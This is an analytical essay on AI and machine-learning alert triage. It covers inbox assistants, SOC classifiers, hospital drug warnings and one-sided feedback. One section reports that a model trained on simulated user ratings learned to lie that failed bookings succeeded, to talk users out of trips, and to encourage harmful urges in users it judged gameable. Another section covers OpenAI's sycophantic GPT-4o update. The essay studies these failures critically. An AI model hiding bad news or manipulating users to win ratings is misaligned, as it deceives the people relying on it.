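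Microsoft gives users more direct control. In Outlook, its Copilot assistant marks incoming mail as high, normal or low priority, using the people on the thread, their job titles and the content. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, Copilot tends to favour mail that requires the user to act. To start the feature, the user must write at least one instruction about what deserves high priority, and one of the suggested examples is "It's about a customer complaint". Few people enjoy reading complaints, so the example shows how users can ask in advance for messages that they might mark down on arrival.

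The instructions can also demote warnings, because another of Microsoft's example criteria is that an email "contains excessive jargon", and a user who gave such mail low priority would demote many engineers' warnings. Copilot doesn't evaluate encrypted messages or anything that a rule has sent to another folder, among other kinds of mail. It also skips messages with very little content, so a two-word email about a gas leak might get no mark.

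Copilot learns from behaviour as well. A Microsoft product manager describes its approach as "watch me and learn how I work", and says its benefits include saving time and relieving the stress of a huge unread inbox. These are reasonable benefits to offer customers, but both would also increase if the assistant ranked bad news lower.

OpenAI has moved from ratings towards instructions for deciding what goes in a user's briefing. In September 2025 it launched Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that did research overnight and presented the results as cards each morning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals used to choose topics, along with past chats, direct requests and connected apps. OpenAI decided to replace Pulse with scheduled tasks, in which the user describes the briefing they want.

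OpenAI's newer personal agents, called dots, run continuously and can text the user first. The *ChatGPT release notes* explain that the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own. The notes give no rule for deciding which updates are worth a text. A user could ask a dot to pass on any report of physical danger, whoever sent it. That instruction would probably improve the boiler email's chances of reaching the user more than any amount of learning from past clicks. But like a customer-service procedure, it covers only the dangers its author thought of.

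None of these companies reports how many genuine warnings its assistant demoted or left out, and Aberdeen and colleagues didn't measure this either. The claim that such assistants bury warnings is therefore an inference from how the objective is calculated and from what happens when developers train language models on user ratings.

### Models trained on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such training directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played users who talked to it and rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to make highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

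One of the study's four settings resembles alert triage. A user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. The assistant then decides whether the user hears about it. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, although nobody had told it to hide errors. In other conversations it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

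In another setting, users told a chatbot playing a therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made only some of these users "gameable", meaning that the chatbot was rewarded for encouraging those users. Even when just 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

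Suppose most managers in a company accept bad news calmly, but a few give low ratings when they receive it. An assistant trained on those ratings could learn to withhold bad news from only those few, who may need it most. The company's average satisfaction would still look normal. Williams and colleagues did not test this case, but it requires the same ability to tell users apart.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of it. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That stopped the booking assistant from learning to lie about success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

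The experiment had no human users, and in the booking setting every simulated user was inclined to punish bad news. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the largest, with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Real ratings can therefore probably have similar effects, but the experiments can't show how common these would be in a working inbox.

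### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Six months after that work, OpenAI had a related problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy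 in check. The company called this an early assessment, and because it made several changes at once, nobody can say how much of the shift came from the ratings.

Before OpenAI launched the new model, its automated evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no formal test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. OpenAI relied on the good results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

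The testers' unease was an ambiguous warning from a few people, and OpenAI gave it less weight because users were satisfied. The A/B test could hardly have supported the testers, because OpenAI judged it partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to the training. If those ratings reward flattery in training, a flattering model will also score well on them in the test. An organisation that tunes triage on satisfaction needs to check it against another measure. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.

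OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That raises the question of whether later feedback would have been better.

### Whether later ratings would help

People are often glad that someone warned them, and a fair measure of satisfaction should include that gratitude. The natural way to capture it is to ask for the rating later. Suppose the manager of the flats rates the contractor's email after the technician's visit, and gives a thumbs-up if the valve was faulty. If the valve was fine, the average rating is still −0.6.

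| Rating | Average score for showing, valve fine | Average score for showing, valve faulty | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day | −0.6 | −0.6 | Hiding always pays |
| After the visit | −0.6 | +1 | 3 in 8 |
| After the visit, with gratitude counted 600 times | −0.6 | +600 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The delay helps because the rating now depends on whether the warning was true. But the assistant would still hide the email, since a 1-in-50 chance is far below 3 in 8. A thumbs-up is worth one point whether the message prevented an explosion or recommended a good restaurant. To reflect the harm at stake, the organisation would have to count a thumbs-up for this warning as about 600 points. It would then be scoring the harm avoided, using the rating as evidence that the warning was true.

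Later ratings work best when the recipient soon learns the truth and connects it with the warning. For example, a cardholder who gets a bank's text about an unfamiliar card payment usually knows whether they made it. Later ratings would also detect the booking assistant's lie, since the traveller eventually finds out there is no ticket. They wouldn't detect the problem with the assistant that talked the user out of the trip, because someone who never tried to travel has no failed booking to discover.

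Waiting also has drawbacks. Google limited how long Priority Inbox waited for a user to act because storing and processing the data took resources. A system that waits months for an outcome also learns slowly. Training a system on reactions later in a conversation may also be dangerous, because the system has more chances to influence them. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but the training was unstable, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

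Even a perfectly timed rating covers only the messages that someone saw. If the assistant hides the contractor's email, c stays at zero however long the organisation waits, unless someone looks through the hidden mail after a boiler fails and counts the email as a miss.

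## Checking the labels taken from analysts' past decisions

Many triage systems learn from trained analysts' decisions instead of recipients' ratings. The developer takes several months of past alerts, labels each one real if an analyst escalated it and harmless if an analyst closed it, and trains a model to predict the label for new alerts. These labels cost almost nothing because the decisions are already in the organisation's records.

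An analyst may close an alert because the activity was innocent, because the logs had too little information to decide, or because no earlier alert of that kind had turned out to be a real threat. The label is "harmless" in each case. The model therefore learns to predict which alerts analysts close, and those alerts are all harmless only if the analysts were right.

The break-even probability shows how much their mistakes matter. Suppose a kind of alert is real with probability p, and analysts recognise a share r of the real ones and never escalate a false one. Their labels then make the probability look like r × p. If t is the break-even probability, the model closes these alerts when r × p is below t, or in other words when p is below t / r. For the severe problems in the example queue, where t is 1 in 10,000, the effect is as follows:

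| Share of real alerts that analysts recognise | Probability below which the model closes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 27% | 1 in 2,700 |
| None | Always closes |

Occasional mistakes by analysts do limited damage, but a consistent mistake is much worse. If analysts always close a certain kind of alert, the model has no example of that kind labeled as real and learns to close them all.

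### How AACT learns from analysts

Sophos, a security company, runs a SOC that watches many customers' networks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the system that closes many of the SOC's alerts. Analysts add an alert to an investigation when they think it is a real threat, and the investigation goes to the customer with advice on what to do. Any alert left out of an investigation is labelled benign immediately. AACT predicts whether an analyst would add a new alert to an investigation.

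It first assigns the alert to a category, based on the detector and rule that raised it or on its title. Then it looks up how analysts have treated that category over the past day, week and 30 days:

investigation rate = alerts that analysts investigated / alerts that analysts triaged

AACT calculates this rate for the alert's customer and for all customers together. It also calculates the rate for each user and machine named in the alert and keeps the highest figure. Two other inputs are how often analysts labelled similar alerts malicious and how long ago the category last appeared. A model made of many small decision trees combines these inputs into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise the alert joins the analysts' queue, which is ranked by score. The analysts' decision updates the rates within five minutes.

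This design adapts quickly without retraining, and analysts can see why an alert received its score. But the customer's own investigation rate for the alert's category influences the score most, so each closure makes the next similar alert more likely to be closed, whether or not the analyst was right.

If a customer has never had an alert in some category, the investigation rate is zero divided by zero. AACT sets it to 0, the same rate as for a category in which analysts have closed a thousand alerts and investigated none. The model can still tell the two apart from other inputs, such as the time since the category last appeared, but only if it learned to do so in training. Turcotte and colleagues mention a sounder method, which is to start each category with an assumed rate. For example, a developer could add one investigated alert and nine closed ones, all imaginary, to every count. A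 new category would then start at 1 in 10, and would fall to 1 in 100 only after analysts had closed 90 alerts.

### What the 1.36% miss rate measures

Over six months in service, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.36%. This low rate depends on a cautious threshold. In tests on past alerts, a threshold of 0.5 would have missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts investigated. A lower threshold cut this to 1.5% and still removed 34% of the test queue.

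Sophos measured the miss rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. The sample is stratified by category, so rare categories get a larger share of it than their numbers would give them. This is a strength, because a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of the most common alerts. Sophos also leaves AACT's own closures out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn from its own decisions.

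The sample still provides little information about the rarest alerts. Six months of data contained 4,002 categories, and 2,246 of them made up 99.8% of the alerts. The other 1,756 categories contained about 2,400 alerts, an average of fewer than 1.5 each. Some of these categories were only badly formatted titles, but one or two alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate for the rest.

In all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert also raised other alerts that AACT passed on to analysts. This is reassuring about attacks that set off many alerts, but less so about an event like the cryptocurrency mining at the Illinois centre, which raised only one.

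Both exceptions happened because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Turcotte and colleagues say customers report most labelling errors, usually in time for Sophos to correct them before the next training run. However, customers receive the investigations but not the closed alerts, so they are probably better at catching false alarms than misses.

The audit also treats the analysts' judgement as the truth. If an analyst reads a sampled alert and wrongly closes it, the audit counts AACT's decision as correct. The 1.36% therefore measures how often AACT closes alerts that analysts would have investigated. Suppose analysts recognise 90% of real alerts, and AACT, having learned from them, closes all of the other 10%. The true miss rate would be 0.9 × 1.36% + 10%, or about 11%.

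Most of those misses would have happened without AACT, since the analysts would have closed the same alerts. Turcotte and colleagues also point out that people make more labelling mistakes as their queue grows, so a shorter queue may improve the labels. But one analyst may notice what another would dismiss. Once the system closes a category of alerts automatically, the analyst who would have noticed something sees only the alerts that are in the sample.

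Sophos shows analysts each alert's score and the main reasons for it. An organisation copying this audit should hide the score on sampled alerts, because seeing a low score encourages analysts to close the alert quickly.

### Alerts that a model declines to score

Some systems, such as the research system DeepCASE, can decline to make a decision. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) examines DeepCASE in detail. DeepCASE combines each alert with the earlier alerts from the same machine and groups similar sequences into clusters. An analyst reads a few sequences from each cluster, and the whole cluster takes the label of the riskiest sequence read. A new alert then takes the label of a nearby cluster.

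DeepCASE leaves an alert for an analyst to label if its neural network isn't confident, if the sequence contains a kind of event absent from the training data, or if no cluster is close enough. These are the ambiguous and unfamiliar alerts that an organisation has most reason to worry about.

Turcotte and colleagues compared DeepCASE with AACT on alerts from simulated attacks on eight test networks. On average, DeepCASE did not score 8,558 of the 127,152 alerts in a test set, and 6,389 of those (75%) were malicious. DeepCASE caught 93.2% of the malicious alerts if the unscored ones are excluded, but 67.0% if they count as misses.

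The attacks followed a script, so the 75% figure may not hold in a working SOC. Still, the comparison shows how much can depend on where undecided alerts go. DeepCASE passes them to a person, whereas CORTEX puts alerts with "insufficient evidence" in the same non-actionable group as harmless ones. If an organisation had treated DeepCASE's unscored alerts as CORTEX does, it would have closed three malicious alerts for every harmless one.

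Reviewing the unscored alerts need not take long. Of these, 6,725 formed 99 new clusters, so an analyst who read ten sequences from each cluster would read 990 instead of 6,725.

Teuwen and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million real alerts collected from an educational institution over about five weeks. None came from a real incident, so the data also included 616 alerts from ten replayed attacks. The imbalance between harmless and real labels affected performance far more than any other characteristic they compared. DeepCASE did better after they removed the alerts from noisy rules, but switching off a rule also removes any rare warning it would have raised.

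### Overridden warnings in hospitals

Medicine offers better evidence about staff decisions because researchers can compare those decisions with patients' records. Hospital software shows a warning when a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient. If a clinician dismisses the warning without changing the order, that is called an override. A developer who wants fewer warnings might treat an override as proof that the warning was useless.

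*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined overrides of warnings about dangerous drug interactions at 36 primary-care practices in the Boston area. Prescribers overrode 60% of the warnings, even though the software's owners had already removed many unimportant ones. The researchers took the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, picked eight overrides at random from each, and judged 158 of the 496 (32%) inappropriate. The drug combinations in these inappropriate overrides could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure in 45 cases, serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of a brain chemical) in 34 and harm to the heart in 26. The study didn't measure how many patients came to harm, and the rate of inappropriate overrides is probably lower among prescribers who override less.

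Prescribers' stated reasons were also unreliable. In 121 cases the override was acceptable and the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the prescriber did so in only 43 (36%). A model trained on stated reasons would therefore learn from many promises that prescribers did not keep.

The quality of these labels varies widely by type of warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for drug allergies, from 27% to 87.5% for warnings about kidney function, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions.

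One study in the review followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Pharmacists judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate, but overrides were less reliable as labels for some of the most serious warnings. For potentially life-threatening allergies, 31% of overrides were inappropriate, compared with 11% for other exact matches between a drug and a recorded allergy. Clinicians rarely overrode warnings that a drug was unsuitable for an older patient, but 18 of those 21 overrides were inappropriate. These groups are small, so a model could get them all wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

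Among patients who received the drug, 16.5 adverse drug events occurred for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones. Most of the events were serious, and the most common was a potentially fatal change in heart rhythm. One patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later, possibly in part because of a drug given after an override. However, the evidence on cause is weak because 52 of the 56 events had other possible explanations.

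The rates also imply that about 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists considered appropriate, because such overrides were much more common. A reasonable decision can still have a bad outcome, so even an expert's judgment of the decision isn't enough to tell whether the danger was real.

### A model trained on ignored reminders

New York University's hospital system used clinicians' past responses to decide when to suppress a different kind of alert, a reminder that a patient is due for a shingles vaccination. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, trained a model to predict whether a clinician would respond to the reminder or order the vaccine. Clinicians had responded at 16% of visits. The model relied heavily on each clinician's past responses and suppressed the reminders it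 scored as least likely to lead to either action.

In a six-week pilot, the hospital turned the model on and off in alternate weeks. Reminders fell by 42.2%, from about 6,124 a week to 3,541. Vaccine orders averaged 326.3 a week with the model on and 331.3 with it off, a difference small enough to be chance. But there were only three weeks of each, and orders varied a good deal from week to week, so the results don't rule out a loss of around 10%.

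This is a sensible place to try the method. A patient who misses one reminder can get the vaccine at a later visit, and the hospital can count vaccine orders to see whether suppressing reminders is causing harm. Shingles is painful and can cause lasting harm, but a delay of a few weeks rarely matters much.

The label is still a poor guide to which patients need the vaccine. If a clinician ignores every reminder, the model learns that reminders to that clinician are useless, and the clinician's patients lose a prompt they may need more than other patients do. The same method would be far riskier for drug-interaction warnings, where a single ignored warning can injure someone and a weekly count of orders wouldn't reveal the injury. Chen and colleagues also note that they can't measure how clinicians would have responded to reminders the clinicians never saw.

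### Why people miss rare targets

Analysts may mislabel rare safety signals more often than other alerts, since laboratory research suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, participants searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

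Many experiments have since repeated the result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell a target from something harmless did not change consistently. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that journals may have published the more striking results, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the average across studies.

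Experts also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test cases into the normal work of specialists who read breast scans. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in those cases, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

People often miss rare kinds of target even when other targets are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise reports that people who look for two targets at once miss the rarer one more often. An analyst who regularly finds real attacks may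 therefore still be poor at spotting an unusual one.

Sawyer and Hancock's phishing experiment is closer to reading security logs than studies in which people look for a shape in a picture, and it also found more misses when malicious emails were rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect is larger when people are told after each decision whether they were right. Analysts seldom get this feedback, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect in a SOC. Still, it is fairly well established that people tend to miss rare targets, and these misses add false "harmless" labels where real examples are already scarce.

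### The case for using analysts' labels

Analysts' decisions are often the best labels an organisation has. They cover every alert that someone reviewed, reflect local knowledge that no public dataset contains, and keep up with new threats. Labels from simulated attacks cover only the attacks someone thought to simulate.

Most dismissals are also right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 medication warnings in an emergency department and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen the drugs because doctors often overrode their warnings. An earlier intensive care study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), covered more than 47,000 overridden warnings. It found that the vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and identified seven adverse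 drug events.

This is a good argument for using the labels to close common alerts whose misses do little harm, but a much weaker one for closing rare and severe alerts. If an override is right 99% of the time, there is still a 1-in-100 chance that the warning was real, which is a hundred times the break-even probability for a severe problem in the example queue. An organisation can therefore keep its analysts' labels, but it should find out which types of alert are mislabelled.

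### Cheap corrections

The simplest check is to have a colleague reread a sample of closed alerts without seeing the first decision. The organisation then compares the two decisions for each type of alert, starting with the types where a miss would do the most harm. Hospital studies suggest that such reviews can be consistent. Slight and colleagues had a doctor independently repeat about a quarter of a pharmacist's chart reviews, and the two agreed closely. Reviewers also agreed closely in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, where they used written criteria for each type of warning.

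A second reader may not catch every miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one experiment in which adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't. Two analysts with the same training may also share a blind spot. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving a label more weight when several analysts have made the same decision. This would reduce the effect of one analyst's slip, but it would also give more weight to a mistake they all make.

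They also suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts, but Slight and colleagues' figures are a reason to test this first. Staff physicians did what they had said they would do, or had a sound reason for the override, in about 47% of the acceptable cases, compared with about 75% for other prescribers.

Some misses are caused by haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people made far fewer misses when they could correct their last response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses to lapses of attention instead. An undo button would be easy to add and would help analysts correct hasty mistakes, but not mistakes they never notice.

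Planting known examples in the queue can also make people more attentive. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 images with known targets into 250 ordinary ones and told participants after each known target whether they had found it. Participants then found more of the real targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planted alerts are therefore unlikely to help much with a kind of incident nobody has imagined.

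Outcome-based labels replace the analyst's guess with what happened later. When an organisation confirms an incident, it can search its closed alerts for the same user, machine or address and correct the labels on the relevant ones. The Illinois centre could have relabelled the five scanning alerts that the database attacker set off a month before the break-in.

Outcomes are also an incomplete check, because many dangerous decisions cause no harm and some harm appears too late for anyone to connect it with the alert. For example, the intensive-care study couldn't have detected most muscle damage from interactions with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, because the damage usually takes longer to develop than a patient's stay. The absence of a bad outcome is therefore only weak evidence that an alert didn't deserve attention, though a confirmed one strongly suggests that it did.

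An "unsure" label lets analysts separate alerts they have shown to be harmless from alerts they closed for lack of evidence. It adds one button and takes perhaps a second of the analyst's time. The developer can leave unsure alerts out of the training data or, better, have someone investigate a sample of them thoroughly. If 5% of the sample turn out to be real, the developer can label the rest as having a 5% chance of being real instead of zero. New alerts that resemble them should go to a person whenever 5% is above the break-even probability, as it is for every severe problem in the example queue.

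## Checking whether closed alerts still produce evidence

A second reader has to reopen an alert to correct an analyst's mistake. When a triage system closes alerts by itself, usually nobody opens them, so the organisation never learns which ones were real. This is one-sided feedback, where people can learn whether an alert was real only if someone inspects it. Analysts find out when an alert they receive is false, but a real alert that the system closed looks the same in the records as the thousands of false ones around it.

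Anyone judging a triage system should ask how they would find out if it began wrongly closing some kind of alert. If only a serious incident would reveal the mistake, the system can't learn from its misses, and its performance figures leave them out.

### The apple-tasting problem

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave this problem its standard form. A learner in a packing plant sees apples one at a time and decides from each one's appearance whether to taste it. Tasting an apple shows whether it is bad but also makes it unsellable, and the learner never finds out whether the apples it doesn't taste are bad.

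Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, define the problem as a game of T rounds. In each round t:

1. The learner sees the features of an item, x_t.
2. It predicts a label, ŷ_t, which is 1 or 0.
3. If it predicted 1, it learns the true label, y_t. If it predicted 0, it learns nothing.
4. The prediction counts as a mistake if ŷ_t differs from y_t, whether or not the learner finds out.

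In triage, x_t is the information the system has about an alert, and a true label of 1 means the alert is real. Predicting 1 sends the alert for review, and predicting 0 closes it. This version counts a wasted review and a miss as equally bad. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, weight the two errors separately, which suits triage better. In their card-fraud example, letting an honest payment through costs nothing, investigating any payment costs something, and letting a fraudulent one through has its own cost.

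Both versions assume that a review always reveals the truth about an alert. The evidence on analysts' labels suggests that reviews are sometimes wrong, so real systems learn more slowly than the theory implies.

### Closing an alert type for good

Suppose a system sends every new type of alert to analysts and closes the type for good if the first 40 alerts reviewed are all harmless. This rule can still close a type that includes real alerts. If a share p of the alerts is real and each alert is independent of the others, the chance that the first 40 are all harmless is (1 − p)^40.

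| Share of the type that is real | Chance that the system closes it for good | Reviews needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 45% | About 150 |
| 1 in 200 | 82% | About 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | About 30,000 |

If a queue had 100 alert types that were each real 1 time in 200, this rule would bury about 82 of them. In the example queue, an alert about a severe problem is worth reviewing if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, so the first three types in the table should stay open if missing a real alert would be severe.

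If the system keeps a harmless alert type open, later reviews show that the type is harmless, and the organisation has lost some time. But closing a dangerous type stops the reviews that could correct the system's estimate, so the estimate stays wrong. The estimate also stays the same if a type is harmless when the system closes it and becomes dangerous later.

Starting each alert type with ten imaginary alerts, one of them investigated, would make the system lower its estimates more slowly. After 40 harmless reviews, it would put the chance of a real alert at 1 in 50. Lowering that estimate to 1 in 10,000 would take 9,990 harmless reviews in total.

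Permanently closing a type of alert can still be the best policy in theory. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a single type of case whose success rate is unknown but never changes. In triage, reviewing a real alert brings a gain and reviewing a harmless one brings a loss. If the organisation values future gains less than present ones, the best policy is to review alerts until the estimated share that are real falls below a cutoff, then stop for good. The cutoff starts low because early reviews provide more valuable information, and it rises towards the break-even probability as evidence builds up. If the organisation gives the distant future the same weight as the present, the best policy always keeps some chance of review, whatever the results so far.

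A team judged on this quarter's workload gives little weight to later benefits, so it may have good reason to stop reviewing closed alerts long before its employer would want. Wei's assumption of a fixed rate also favours stopping, because the real rate can change as attackers and products change.

### What random review guarantees

The alternative is to review a few of the alerts that the system would otherwise close. Take any method that learns well when it always hears the truth, and suppose that it makes at most M₊ wasted reviews and M₋ misses along the way. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a method for one-sided feedback. Over T items, the expected number of mistakes is at most

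M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from balancing wasted reviews against misses. Suppose the system reviews a random share q of the alerts it would otherwise close. This adds at most qT wasted reviews. With full feedback, the system would discover each miss immediately. Now it discovers a miss only when a random review catches one like it, which takes about 1/q tries, so the misses add up to about M₋/q. The total, M₊ + qT + M₋/q, is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), and substituting that value gives the formula.

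Suppose M₊ is 20 and M₋ is 4, so a system with full feedback would make at most 24 mistakes. With one-sided feedback and 10,000 alerts, the best q is 2% and the limit is 420 mistakes. With a million alerts, the best q falls to 0.2% and the limit rises to 4,020. The limit keeps growing, but as a share of all alerts it drops from 4.2% to 0.4%. After a wrongful permanent closure, by contrast, the system keeps missing the same share of real alerts indefinitely.

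If a miss is C times as bad as a wasted review, the same arithmetic gives √(C × M₋/T) as the best share to review. For a million alerts and an M₋ of 4, that is about 0.6% when a miss is 10 times as bad and 20% when it is 10,000 times as bad. An organisation can't know M₋ in advance, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a single sampling rate for every type of alert is a poor choice.

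No cleverer method can avoid mistakes altogether. Raman and colleagues found that, depending on the problem, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows with √T or grows with T. Suppose that only one kind of alert among many is ever real, and the system doesn't know which. With full feedback, it can close everything until it learns of its first miss, so it makes only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the number of mistakes grows with √T. If instead every kind except one is real, the system can review everything until it meets the harmless kind, so it makes only one mistake even with one-sided feedback. One-sided feedback therefore causes far more mistakes when real alerts are the exception, as rare safety signals are.

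The reviews don't have to be random; a system could review every hundredth closure, for example. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) proves that methods without randomness can learn whatever random ones can, but they make more mistakes in the worst case. The gap is widest when even the best available rule is sometimes wrong. If that rule makes 1,000 mistakes in a million items, a random method makes roughly 2,000 on a hard problem and a non-random one roughly 32,000, ignoring constants and slower-growing terms. A fixed schedule can also coincide with a regular event, such as a nightly backup, and pick the same harmless event every time.

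An analyst searching old closures can choose which items to examine first, which helps somewhat. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that even then, some learnable problems lead to about √n mistakes for n items.

### What a random sample finds and costs

Suppose the system has closed the type that is real 1 time in 50, and 50 such alerts arrive each week. On average, one of them is real. If analysts review a random 1% of closures, they read one of these alerts every two weeks and find a real one every 100 weeks on average. By then the system has closed about 99 real alerts that nobody read. The analysts have a 37% chance of finding no real alert in the first 100 weeks. For the type that is real 1 time in 200, the average wait is 400 weeks, or nearly eight years.

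A 10% sample would take five reviews a week and cut the wait for the first type to ten weeks. A larger sample finds real alerts sooner, but each one still takes 50 reviews on average. Whether finding them sooner justifies the extra reviews depends on how much harm each miss does. If each miss costs 10,000 units, keeping the type closed costs 10,000 a week, and the organisation should review every alert, which costs 50. If each miss costs 10, closing the type was the right decision, and a small sample is enough to check that the rate hasn't risen.

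The sample therefore mainly provides labels. It catches very few of the real alerts, but one real case gives the organisation a reason to reopen that alert type. Three weeks of full review would then produce 150 labels.

A sample drawn evenly from the whole queue will probably miss rare alerts. In the example queue, the worse of the two systems closed 90,000 alerts, including all five severe ones. A 1% sample of those would take 900 reviews a year and have about a 5% chance of including any of the five. Sampling each category separately, as Sophos does with AACT, helps. But if a severe type appears only five times a year, a 1% sample would include about one such alert every 20 years, so it is far simpler to review all five.

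Tax authorities have long collected this kind of evidence. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a stratified random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits people it considers high-risk to collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), which used the agency's audit data, found that a single system doing both jobs could raise revenue more efficiently while keeping the estimate accurate. It also found that methods tuned more closely to revenue tended to audit fewer returns that needed no correction. Such an audit looks wasted if judged only by revenue, just as a random review of a harmless alert looks wasted if judged only by workload. Rewarding a triage system for reducing workload therefore creates pressure to cut the random reviews that could reveal the warnings it misses.

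### Retraining and testing on reviewed alerts

Regular retraining may not correct a model's mistakes if the only new labels come from alerts that the model chose to send for review. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, adapted here to triage. Every alert is real, with 10% of kind A and 90% of kind B. The model has a single setting, which can be zero or higher. At zero, the model rates alerts of both kinds as equally likely to be real or harmless. Raising the setting increases the estimated probability that A is real and lowers it for B.

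If the developer trained this model on every alert, the best setting would be zero, because B is so much more common. But at any setting above zero, the model sends only A for review. All of those alerts turn out to be real, so retraining pushes the setting to its maximum, where the model's confidence that B is harmless is as high as it can go, even though the alerts themselves haven't changed. A model that scored the two kinds separately wouldn't make this mistake, but it would still get no new evidence about B.

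Valdrighi and colleagues suggest giving each unreviewed item a range for its chance of being real, instead of leaving it out. The developer trains the model against the worst case in that range. They prove that each retrained model stays within a limited distance of the one complete labels would have produced, and that this limit tightens as the ranges narrow. In experiments on lending, the method did almost as well as training with every label. Someone still has to supply a sensible range for each type of alert, and a random sample is the most direct way to get one.

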